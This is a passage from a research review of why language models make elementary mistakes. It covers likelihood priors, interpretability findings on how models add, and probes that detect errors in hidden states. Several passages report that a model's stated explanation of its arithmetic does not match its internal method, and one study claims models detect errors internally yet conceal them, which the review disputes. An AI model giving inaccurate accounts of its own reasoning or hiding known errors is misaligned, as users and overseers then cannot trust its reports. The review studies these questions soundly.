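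In the initial tests, o1 did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one, often scoring close to 100%. Scores that high can't show which version is harder, so the team made two of the tasks more difficult. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, except when the hidden sentence was an ordinary one. In forming acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens on the second letters. It seems to have made up for the unfamiliarity by reasoning more.

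McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which the pull could persist after this kind of training. It could affect each step as the model writes it, as Prabhakar and colleagues found earlier for ordinary models that write out their reasoning. Or it could affect the choice between several lines of reasoning, if the one that ends in a more ordinary answer looks more plausible. They couldn't tell without access to the hidden text.

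No one seems to have directly replicated the study on models from 2025 or 2026. o1 is two years old, and the strongest models now get nearly all simple text tasks right, so they would probably make too few errors on the original tasks to reveal an effect. A useful replication would need very improbable answers and tasks hard enough to cause errors.

The closest recent evidence comes from *When are likely answers right?*, in which Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested small, openly available Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. They measured the probability that a model gives its whole response after seeing the question, which combines the prior with the fit and so doesn't isolate the prior's effect. Across different questions, likelier responses were usually right more often, most clearly in mathematics. Among several responses to the same question, the likelier one was not reliably correct.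 Adjusting token selection to produce likelier responses didn't reliably improve accuracy either.

Text to which a model assigns high probability is often correct, which is a problem for any simple version of the statistical account. The pull towards likely text helps most of the time. But when the model gives a wrong answer to a particular question a higher probability than the right one, choosing the likelier response makes an error more likely.

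On one benchmark, which tests whether responses follow formatting instructions, base models' likelier responses were more often wrong. One would expect ordinary-looking text to compete with such unusual demands. After post-training, the relationship between likelihood and correctness became slightly positive. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base model may have seen too few instructions in training, which would make this a rare task.

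*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) proposes much the same mechanism for false statements, in which frequent but non-factual associations override factual ones. The idea has support beyond the group that first proposed it, but nobody has measured how much of the remaining error in a current model it explains.

### Does predicting one token at a time force errors?

In principle, a model that predicts text one token at a time could give each correct digit a probability of 1 and never get a sum wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, set out the best defence of this method against critics, who often blame it for models' elementary errors. The defence rests on the chain rule of probability, which lets a model build up the probability of a whole text token by token. The rule holds for every possible distribution over texts, including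 one in which every sum is correct.

A standard explanation is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. This accumulation matters little when the answer is a single number. Bachmann and Nagarajan regard it as a failure to carry out a plan that the model may well have learned.

More seriously, the defence covers only what a given model can represent. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old type of model that predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", because both end in "out of". If the right continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. More training on the same objective wouldn't fix this. Current models use the whole sentence, so they avoid this particular error.

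Training may not find a perfect predictor even when one exists. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with a puzzle on a map where several separate paths lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of all the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write down the path between the two. An easy method is to trace the path back from the goal and then reverse it.

During training, the model predicts each point on the path after seeing all the earlier points of the correct answer. After the first step there is only one way onward, so the model can find the next point by looking up the previous one in the list, without considering where the path leads. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and once the model has learned this shortcut for the other steps, little training signal remains for learning to do that. When the trained model has to find a path by itself, it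 has no good basis for choosing the first step.

Models of two designs failed in this way on new maps of the same kind they had trained on. Training a model to predict several tokens at once, without showing it the earlier part of the answer, solved the problem in some settings. The result refutes the idea that a simple method plus enough examples guarantees success. But the puzzle is artificial, so the result doesn't show that the same shortcut causes a chatbot's arithmetic mistakes.

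The third limit is the text the predictor is trained to match. A perfect model of Internet text would reproduce its falsehoods as often as people write them. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained on error-free text would still make some errors.

"Next-token prediction" is a slightly misleading name for the cause. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time, and they don't think this matters statistically. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models how text is distributed to be sensitive to the probability of words, whatever its training objective. If they are right, a developer who found another way to learn from the same text would probably still get "own" for "owl". Rewards for correct answers are more promising because they change what the model has to match. o1 improved a great deal with them, but it still tended towards likely answers.

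### When the pull has done its work

Next-token statistics explain much less about what a model does after it gives a wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which a pen is $2 cheaper than a pencil and the two together cost $2.50. They asked for the price of the pen first, then an explanation. GPT-4 answered $1.25. In its explanation, it correctly worked out that the pencil costs $2.25, but then wrote that 2.25 − 2 = 1.25. When asked to explain first, it subtracted correctly and answered $0.25.

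Word statistics can explain some of this. Half of $2.50 is an easy first guess, and once "$1.25" is in the text, the explanation is likely to end with it. But GPT-4's other reply shows that it could do the subtraction, and it still didn't comment on the false line.

The researchers also collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4 to counting, word-swapping and cipher questions, and after each one asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10. GPT-4 gave the lowest rating, 1, every time, and once explained that counting characters is straightforward for a computer program. That explanation sounds like a description of computers in general, and a likely thing to write about counting, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether anything inside GPT-4 differed between its right and wrong answers.

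Next-token statistics might also explain why models fail to catch their errors. If a model checks its answer by generating more text, the prior that favoured the wrong answer may also make it look right on a second reading. This could well be true of "own" and "owl", where the wrong sentence is the more sensible one. But it is a poor explanation for 2.25 − 2 = 1.25, because the answer looks wrong to anyone who can subtract, as GPT-4 could.

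## How models add numbers and where a sum goes wrong

GPT-4, which wrote the false line 2.25 − 2 = 1.25, has no built-in calculator. It learned some way of adding and subtracting during pretraining. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, have tried to identify such methods, mostly by studying sums that a model answers without writing out any steps.

### Many partial rules

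*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four openly available models, two of them versions of Meta's Llama 3, and found neither anything like the columns and carries of the school method nor a store of memorised answers. The researchers gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different sum. If the answer changed a lot, the component mattered. A few components copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, and the middle and later layers then built up the answer there.

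Within each of those layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) accounted for most of the computation. A neuron is a small unit that outputs a single number, and most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. The number 158 gets support from more of the active rules than any other number does, even though no single rule picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

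The researchers then switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still made the right answer more likely.

In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more neurons applied to the incorrect ones on average, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. The neurons' combined push towards the right number was slightly weaker for the incorrect answers, but this difference is small and doesn't predict which sums will go wrong.

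### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in how models store numbers. They gave three models every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. The hidden state for a number a roughly followed a helix, with one part that grows steadily with a and others that go round in circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

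On the circle with T = 10, the number 36 sits at the same point as 6, 16 and 26, so the position gives the last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd from even. Adding works like turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59 on the T = 10 circle, the hand moves six tenths of a full turn and then another nine tenths. It stops at five tenths, so the answer ends in 5. The model's answer is the number that best fits all the circles and the straight part together.

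Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing the helix from GPT-J, an open model from 2021, impaired addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, and their account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than it fits the other two models.

The circles may protect a model against imprecision, since a tiny error in position along a line is enough to turn 95 into 94. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's stored numbers and used it to add. The fit was almost perfect, but for sums up to 100 this method got fewer than 20% right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

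The rules and the circles are largely compatible, since a neuron that responds to one part of the ten-circle behaves like a rule about last digits. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in Llama 3.1 8B as a "truly general and reliable algorithm" made of parallel parts, and says the model should handle new sums as long as this algorithm controls the output. "General" seems fair, since the same model also uses addition to work with months. According to *a geometric calculator*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, it finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting 14 to February. "Reliable" is harder to accept, because the model got 2% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 two-digit sums wrong.

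### Rough size and exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, works out 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced how these influenced one another during the calculation.

The computation split into two paths. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude had in effect memorised the single-digit addition table. Together the two paths gave 95.

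A rough estimate is enough here because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, the nearest candidate, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is wrong by exactly ten. Lindsey and colleagues traced a correct answer, so this error is only what their account would predict. GPT-J's errors fit the prediction well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were ten too low and 28% were ten too high.

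*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of features, for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The split between the two is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Claude or of Anthropic's method. Lindsey and colleagues say that method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

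Claude also used the same machinery when the text didn't ask for a sum. In an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it had to predict the year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The features for 6 + 9 were active, and when the team replaced them with features for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

### Carries close to a whole number

A student adding 478 and 256 by the school method starts with the units. 8 + 6 is 14, so the student writes 4 and carries 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so the student writes 3 and carries 1. The hundreds come to 7, and the answer is 734. If the student forgets the carry from the units, the tens column comes to 12 and the answer is 724, with only the tens digit wrong, by one.

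A model writes the same answer from the left. Before it writes the 3 in 734, it must allow for a carry from a column it hasn't written yet. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how models do this, mainly using Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The researchers checked the results on Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. All three models read and write each digit as a separate token.

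Wen and colleagues define a carry potential for each digit:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the tens digit of 478 + 256, Φ is 14/10, or 1.4, and the carry is 1.

Their hypothesis is that the model holds a slightly noisy estimate of Φ and rounds that down:

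carry used = ⌊Φ + noise⌋

If the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number, the carry is off by one and so is the digit. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is close to 1 or 2 and rare when it is near 1.5. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in all three models. With a noise standard deviation of about 0.05, the formula accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's error rate. At the digit position they examined most closely, 657 of 705 errors (93%) were off by one.

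By this reasoning, 478 + 256 is one of the safer sums. The table compares it with two nearby sums at the same noise level.

| Correct sum | Units column | Φ at the tens digit | Answer after a slip | Chance of the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 478 + 256 = 734 | 14 | 1.4 | 724 | practically none |
| 478 + 252 = 730 | 10 | 1.0 | 720 | 50% |
| 478 + 251 = 729 | 9 | 0.9 | 739 | 2% |

These percentages are surely too high for such short sums, because the noise level comes from much harder ones. The noise level rose to 0.12 when Qwen3-4B added four numbers and to 0.25 when it added five. At 0.25, even a potential of 1.4 would lose its carry about 5% of the time.

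One recorded error shows a false carry. Asked to add 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401, a model wrote 1,315,289,000,060 instead of 1,315,288,899,060. The first wrong digit is the 9 in the millions place. The last six digits of the three numbers add to 899,060, so Φ was 0.899 and the correct carry was 0, but the model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would give.

Other evidence comes from changing the hidden states. When Wen and colleagues pushed a hidden state in the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2, the digit changed. In the examples they show, errors near a boundary flipped after a smaller push than stable correct answers did. They also rebuilt each digit from two probes, one for the column's own sum and one for the carry, and 86.7% of the rebuilt digits were correct. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while supplying the true column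 sum raised it only to 90.5%, so estimating the carry is evidently the weaker step. Another of their probes could often detect a wrong digit from the same hidden states.

### Where the carry explanation fails

When GPT-J's answer is off by ten, the cause doesn't seem to be a lost carry, though the error also looks like one. If it were, the units digits should add up to ten or more especially often when the answer is ten too low, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they didn't. The fault seemed to lie in the last stage, where GPT-J turns its internal result into a token. There it also gave high scores to numbers ten away from the answer, and it tended to score smaller numbers higher.

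GPT-J writes each of these answers as a single token, so it never has to carry from one written digit to the next. An answer of 724 could therefore have at least two causes. The model might have lost a carry if it writes one digit at a time, or picked a number near the right answer if it writes 724 as one token. A user who sees only the answer can't tell which happened.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave several small models 16,991 multiplications. The noise formula fit Qwen3.5-2B's errors less well than a constant error rate did. The model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, against 44% by chance. That would make sense if the model stored parity more reliably than the digit itself, as a circle with T = 2 might allow. But Llama and Gemma models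 of similar size showed no such pattern, possibly because they were too inaccurate for it to appear.

### Asking a model how it added

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the features behind the answer followed the same rough and exact paths as before. The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its predictions, so its explanations need not match its method.

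A correct description wouldn't be good evidence of introspection either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may accurately call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to. To count as introspection, a description must also depend on the internal state it describes.

Suppose a model gives the incorrect answer 724 and the user asks what went wrong. People usually explain that error by saying "I forgot to carry the 1", so the model is likely to write the same thing whatever caused the error. The explanation might be true for one of Wen and colleagues' models, but it would probably be false for GPT-J, which rarely missed by ten because of a carry. The reply also isn't evidence that the model had detected the error, since the user's question implied that something was wrong.

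Asking the model to redo the sum, with the written steps before the answer, is more useful than asking it to explain an answer it has already given. Claude's explanation of 95 came after the answer, so it could not have influenced the result. One traced sum can't show how often such explanations are wrong.

### An approximate method that training produced

These findings support part of the statistical account, which predicts wrong answers when a model can only roughly estimate how well each candidate fits the question. A noisy carry is one such estimate. When Φ is close to 1, 720 and 730 fit about equally well by the model's estimate, so a preference for familiar text could determine which one it gives. GPT-J's leaning towards smaller numbers might be such a preference, because small numbers are common in text, but Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't test this.

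The findings give much less support to the idea that common answers displace correct ones, because whether a carry falls near a boundary depends on the digits in the sum and has no obvious connection to how often people write the numbers.

The kind of network these models use can learn to add without this imprecision. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer only to add and verified that its method also covered the rare cases. Wen and colleagues examined models from this line of work and found that one with incomplete training made the same errors near whole numbers. In the fully trained model, the hidden states for different digits were much more clearly separate.

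*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication learned an explicit carry when its answers had a space before each digit. The paper says large models lack an explicit carry because their training data never required them to learn one. This is plausible, since exact long sums are a tiny part of that data, but nobody has tested it by changing the data a large model is trained on.

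The tracing covers only the steps up to the model's choice of the wrong digit, so it can't explain why the model then continues as if 724 were correct.

### From mental arithmetic to current models

The models in these studies are small or more than a year old, and the researchers usually made them answer without writing out intermediate steps. The best link to larger models is the addition study by Bie and colleagues. They asked the leading models of 2025 to add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They analysed the answers but not the models' hidden states.

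Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were what they call close carry errors. The model carried when the next column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These are the cases in which Φ tends to be near a whole number. The errors also occurred more or less independently, so that a sum with n such columns came out right with a probability of about

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of a slip at each one. Two 75-digit numbers typically have about 15 close carries. If p were 1%, the model would get 86% of such sums right. Independent noise at each carry would produce this pattern, so Claude Opus 4.1 may well have added in much the same way as the small Qwen models.

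GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly made a different mistake, adding the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a digit or more. Wen and colleagues' account of carries doesn't cover this mistake. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, with any remainder in a shorter token at the end, and it did better when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three.

Writing out the steps makes addition much easier for a model. Once it has written that 8 + 6 is 14, it can read the carry from the text instead of estimating it from the columns to the right. It still computes each step internally, but only with single digits. This fits the large gain in arithmetic that Kelly and colleagues saw when they gave recent models more time to reason. A calculator helps even more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made very few errors at any length when it could run code.

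The research on unaided addition is therefore most relevant to numbers that a model writes without stopping to calculate, such as a total in the middle of a paragraph or the year in a citation. A model with a calculator can still make this kind of error if it doesn't use the tool. Some of Gemini's remaining mistakes happened this way, and in the rest it miscopied the correct sum that the code had returned.

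## Whether a model's internal states register its errors, and why its check misses them

A model that writes 724 for 478 + 256 usually carries on as if the number were right. On the self-monitoring account, the model may lack an error signal, or it may have one and not use it. Developers would have to create a missing signal, but they would only have to make the model act on an existing one. Probes need access to hidden states, so most of the evidence comes from small, openly available models.

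### Reading the right answer behind a wrong one

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to add pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. Gemma got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and all but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit. The researchers therefore trained probes on the hidden state for the equals sign, the last token before the model writes that digit.

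Some probes learned to predict the digit that Gemma was about to write, and others learned to predict the correct digit. The 800 sums in the experiment were chosen so that Gemma got half of them wrong. Both kinds of probe exceeded 90% accuracy in the last few layers. A probe that merely copied Gemma's choice would have found the correct digit only half the time. To score 90% overall, the probe for the correct digit must have found it in at least about 80% of the sums that Gemma got wrong.

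One successful probe reads the digit as an angle, which fits the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. A probe that looked for the digit along a straight line failed.

The two readings together make an error detector, which flags an error whenever the predicted digit and the correct digit differ. Sun and colleagues also trained a small network to predict directly whether the answer would be right. Most designs were more than 90% accurate, and the best reached about 95%.

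That accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because Gemma rarely gets these sums wrong. Suppose it makes 100 errors in 10,000 ordinary sums, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. The detector would catch 95 errors but also flag 495 of the 9,900 correct answers, so about five in six alarms would be false. The hidden states can therefore contain a clear error signal and still be a poor basis for deciding when to interrupt the model.

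The signal also appears when Gemma works through a word problem. One problem asked for the total of 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour, and Gemma answered 2,745 instead of 2,645. When the model wrote each step in a fixed format, detectors classified 80% to 90% of the steps correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Detectors trained only on bare sums did nearly as well, at about 85%. On steps written in ordinary prose, the best detector reached 72%.

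Whenever a detector flagged a step, Sun and colleagues then added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo the sum. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best remarks, Gemma fixed 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. When told that the step was "definitely wrong", it fixed only 9%. Gemma had to write the new answer straight after the equals sign, so it probably repeated the calculation that had just failed. The low repair rate is therefore weak evidence against the detector's signal.

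### Could the probe be doing the sum?

A probe learns from labelled examples, and the hidden states it reads contain the two numbers in the question, so it might learn to add them itself. The correct answer would then come from the probe and not from the model.

To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5 of Gemma's 26 layers. These read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a probe able to add should have found the answer at that layer too. But probes found the correct answer reliably only in much later layers, after Gemma had done most of the computation.

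This control shows that the probe doesn't do the whole sum, but the probe might still finish a sum the model has partly done. Sun and colleagues accept this, and think the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model fails to decode fully. The work on carries suggests what this information might be. Wen and colleagues trained a probe to read the total of a single column, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and it was correct 89% of the time. A model that writes a wrong digit has therefore usually added the column correctly and misjudged the carry. A probe could combine that column total with a better estimate of the carry to name the right digit, and this would still count as an error signal even though the model never represented that digit as a finished result.

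The results for other operations vary widely. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes on every layer and counted how often at least one of them found the correct result when the model's answer was wrong. This happened for 94.4% of wrong divisions, 56.8% of wrong subtractions and 26.3% of wrong multiplications. The model got only 5.9% of divisions right, so for most divisions it wrote a wrong answer even though a probe could read the correct one at some layer. Counting a success at any layer makes these figures generous, and the subtraction figure rests on few cases because the model got 99.8% of subtractions right. For most wrong multiplications, the model apparently didn't represent the correct product, at least in a form these probes could read. Its internal states might still have indicated that the answer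 was doubtful.

Štefánik and colleagues also pushed hidden states towards the correct result and repaired up to 30% of wrong multiplications and 42% of wrong divisions. But they had to know the right answer to choose the direction of the push, so a model couldn't correct itself this way.

### Facts and familiar names

Factual errors leave a similar trace. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on ten kinds of task. Earlier studies had usually probed the last token of the question or of the reply. Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

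They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table compares the probe with the best of several detectors that used only the model's token probabilities.

| Task | Mistral 7B, token probabilities | Mistral 7B, probe | Llama 3 8B, token probabilities | Llama 3 8B, probe |
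|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose between answers. They drew 30 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probe score for correctness. For some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They suggest that the model's tendency to produce likely text may override whatever favours the true answer. If so, next-token statistics would both produce the error and explain why the signal has so little influence.

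The signal looks weaker for errors that a model repeats. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by how the model answered them over the 30 tries and trained probes to recognise each type. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 on questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 on those where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. This is discouraging for current models, because nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures on easy questions are repeats.

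The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one task often had some success on another, but it rarely did better than token probabilities alone. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The models seem to have several error signals, each tied to a kind of task, so training a model to act on one might not improve its checking on other kinds of task.

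Claude 3.5 Haiku has a mechanism of this general kind that does affect its answers. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that by default the model says it can't answer a question, and that features for familiar names switch this response off. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes the mechanism as one that inhibits hallucination. When the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, the features wrongly switch off the default response and the model guesses.

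Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), found corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B and altered them. Depending on the change, the model either refused to answer questions about things it knew or invented details about unknown things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training apparently reused a mechanism that pretraining had produced.

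The mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, which makes it a poor guard against elementary errors, because easy questions are almost always about familiar things. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and the mechanism operated on this false fact as it did on true ones. A familiarity check could not have caught the mistake, because the Eiffel Tower is familiar.

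### Error or only difficulty?

Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe that detected only question difficulty would predict errors fairly well. Its accuracy would not show whether the model had registered a mistake in the answer it gave.

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that this accounts for much of the apparent signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of hidden states with predictions based only on the prompt, including the question's category. The hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper's explanation is that a model's hidden states must contain its decision to refuse, because refusing is something the model does, but they need not represent whether an answer is true, because that depends on the world. This argument is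 good for obscure facts but much weaker for sums, where the numbers in the prompt determine the right answer.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, compared the probe with a strong detector built from all the output-side signals they could observe. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Earlier studies had usually compared probes with weaker detectors. The hidden states could still contain an error signal despite these small gains, since most of it may already be observable from the output.

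A fairer test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps the difficulty the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Once the researcher accounted for difficulty, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across different questions. They could still separate a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. Difficulty inflates the usual scores but doesn't explain the whole signal, at least in these unusual models.

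*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest models in this work. It reports probes of nine open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the finished chain of thought distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 when the reasoning was correct and 4.55 when it was incorrect. The researchers conclude that the models detect their errors internally and conceal them.

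"Conceal" is too strong, and their own results call for caution. When they used the probe to choose the best of twelve attempts at each problem, the 3B model's accuracy was 62%, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For a 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. Nearly 90% of the problems had at least one correct attempt, so a probe that could reliably tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem would have done far better. When attempts at the same problem were compared directly, the wrong ones did get higher error scores than the right ones, clearly so in three of the four models examined. The probe probably picks up both errors and the difficulty of the problem, but mostly difficulty.

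The result for the 72B model is harder to interpret. Its AUROC was 0.977, but that comes from cross-validation on only 100 problems. The model also solved just 33% of them, while the 3B model solved 53%, so something other than weak reasoning may have spoiled many of its answers. For example, if the software cut some answers off early, a probe could easily have detected the unfinished ones.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to improve the reasoning. They removed the "error" direction from the hidden states, asked the model to revise suspect answers and transplanted hidden states from correct attempts into new ones. None of this helped much, and one version of the transplant reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects the quality of the reasoning but can't steer it. The drop to zero is poor evidence for that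 claim, because a transplant that stops the model working would hide any useful effect. The attempts do show that reading the signal is much easier than using it to improve the model's reasoning.

The hidden states of larger models also contain more accurate information about some facts than their written answers do. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, a simple formula fitted to the hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answer did. The formula usually had a few dozen true values to learn from, which gave it an advantage over the written answers. But it could also beat them after learning only from other statistics. These are not elementary questions, but the result makes it less likely that hidden knowledge is limited to very small models.

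### How small models check a sum

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) uses more than probes to trace how four small models check a sum: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3-Mini and two versions of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, one specialised in mathematics.

Each prompt contained a short word problem and a worked solution. Jane has 5 apples, say, and buys 8 more. The solution says that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model must continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers put a mistake in the sum, in the final statement or in both:

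- 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples.
- 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples.
- 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples.

A person who can add will reject all three. The models did much worse on the last kind, where the two numbers agree. To score a point, a model had to both reject the flawed solution and accept the correct version.

| Model | Wrong number in the sum only | Same wrong number in both places |
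|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models gave the correct result every time they had to complete the sum themselves, so inability to add can't explain the missed errors. The contrast was most striking in the mathematical Qwen model, which caught almost every error that produced a mismatch but almost none of the others.

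To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on a flawed solution with its activity on the correct version. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the verdict, and found that fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce it. Many of these led to attention heads in the middle layers. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its attention scores show which tokens it draws on.

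Some of these heads, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, responded to matching digits. If the equation gave 16 and the final statement also had 16, the head linked the two 1s and the two 6s. If the final statement had 13, it linked only the 1s. Because these heads only compare the two written numbers, "5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples" passes even though the true sum is 13.

The researchers confirmed with an intervention that these heads influence the model's verdict. They ran Qwen-2.5 on solutions like the one with 16 in both places, but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with amplified patterns from solutions where only the sum was wrong. The model then rejected many of the solutions it had previously accepted. Changing six randomly chosen heads had no comparable effect. The other three models gave similar results.

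This check often misses a model's own errors, because a model that has written a wrong sum usually copies the result into its conclusion, so the two agree. In the pen-and-pencil puzzle, GPT-4 first gave the price as $1.25 and later wrote 2.25 − 2 = 1.25, which matches the earlier answer. A check based on matching digits would have passed this reply, though nobody has traced how GPT-4 produced it internally.

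### A check that runs too early

The four models could add 5 and 8, so they might have compared their own result with the one written in the solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models compute the sum mostly in the higher layers, above the consistency heads. They also trained probes to read the correct result, 13, from the models' internal states when the solution had 16 in both places. In Qwen-2.5, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers.

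The order matters because a layer can't use anything that the layers above it compute. The consistency heads compare digits in the middle of the stack, a few layers before the correct sum is available. A result from the top of the stack can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it down and reads it as new text. If the model first wrote "5 + 8 = 13", its consistency heads would have a 13 to compare with the 16.

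Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by copying information from a late layer to an early one. Every result in their problems lay between 10 and 19, so only the second digit could be wrong. When the model processes the first digit, its upper layers compute the prediction for the second, so their hidden state should contain the correct 3. They took the hidden state from layer 22 at that point and added it to layer 1 at the next token, where the model processes the incorrect 6.

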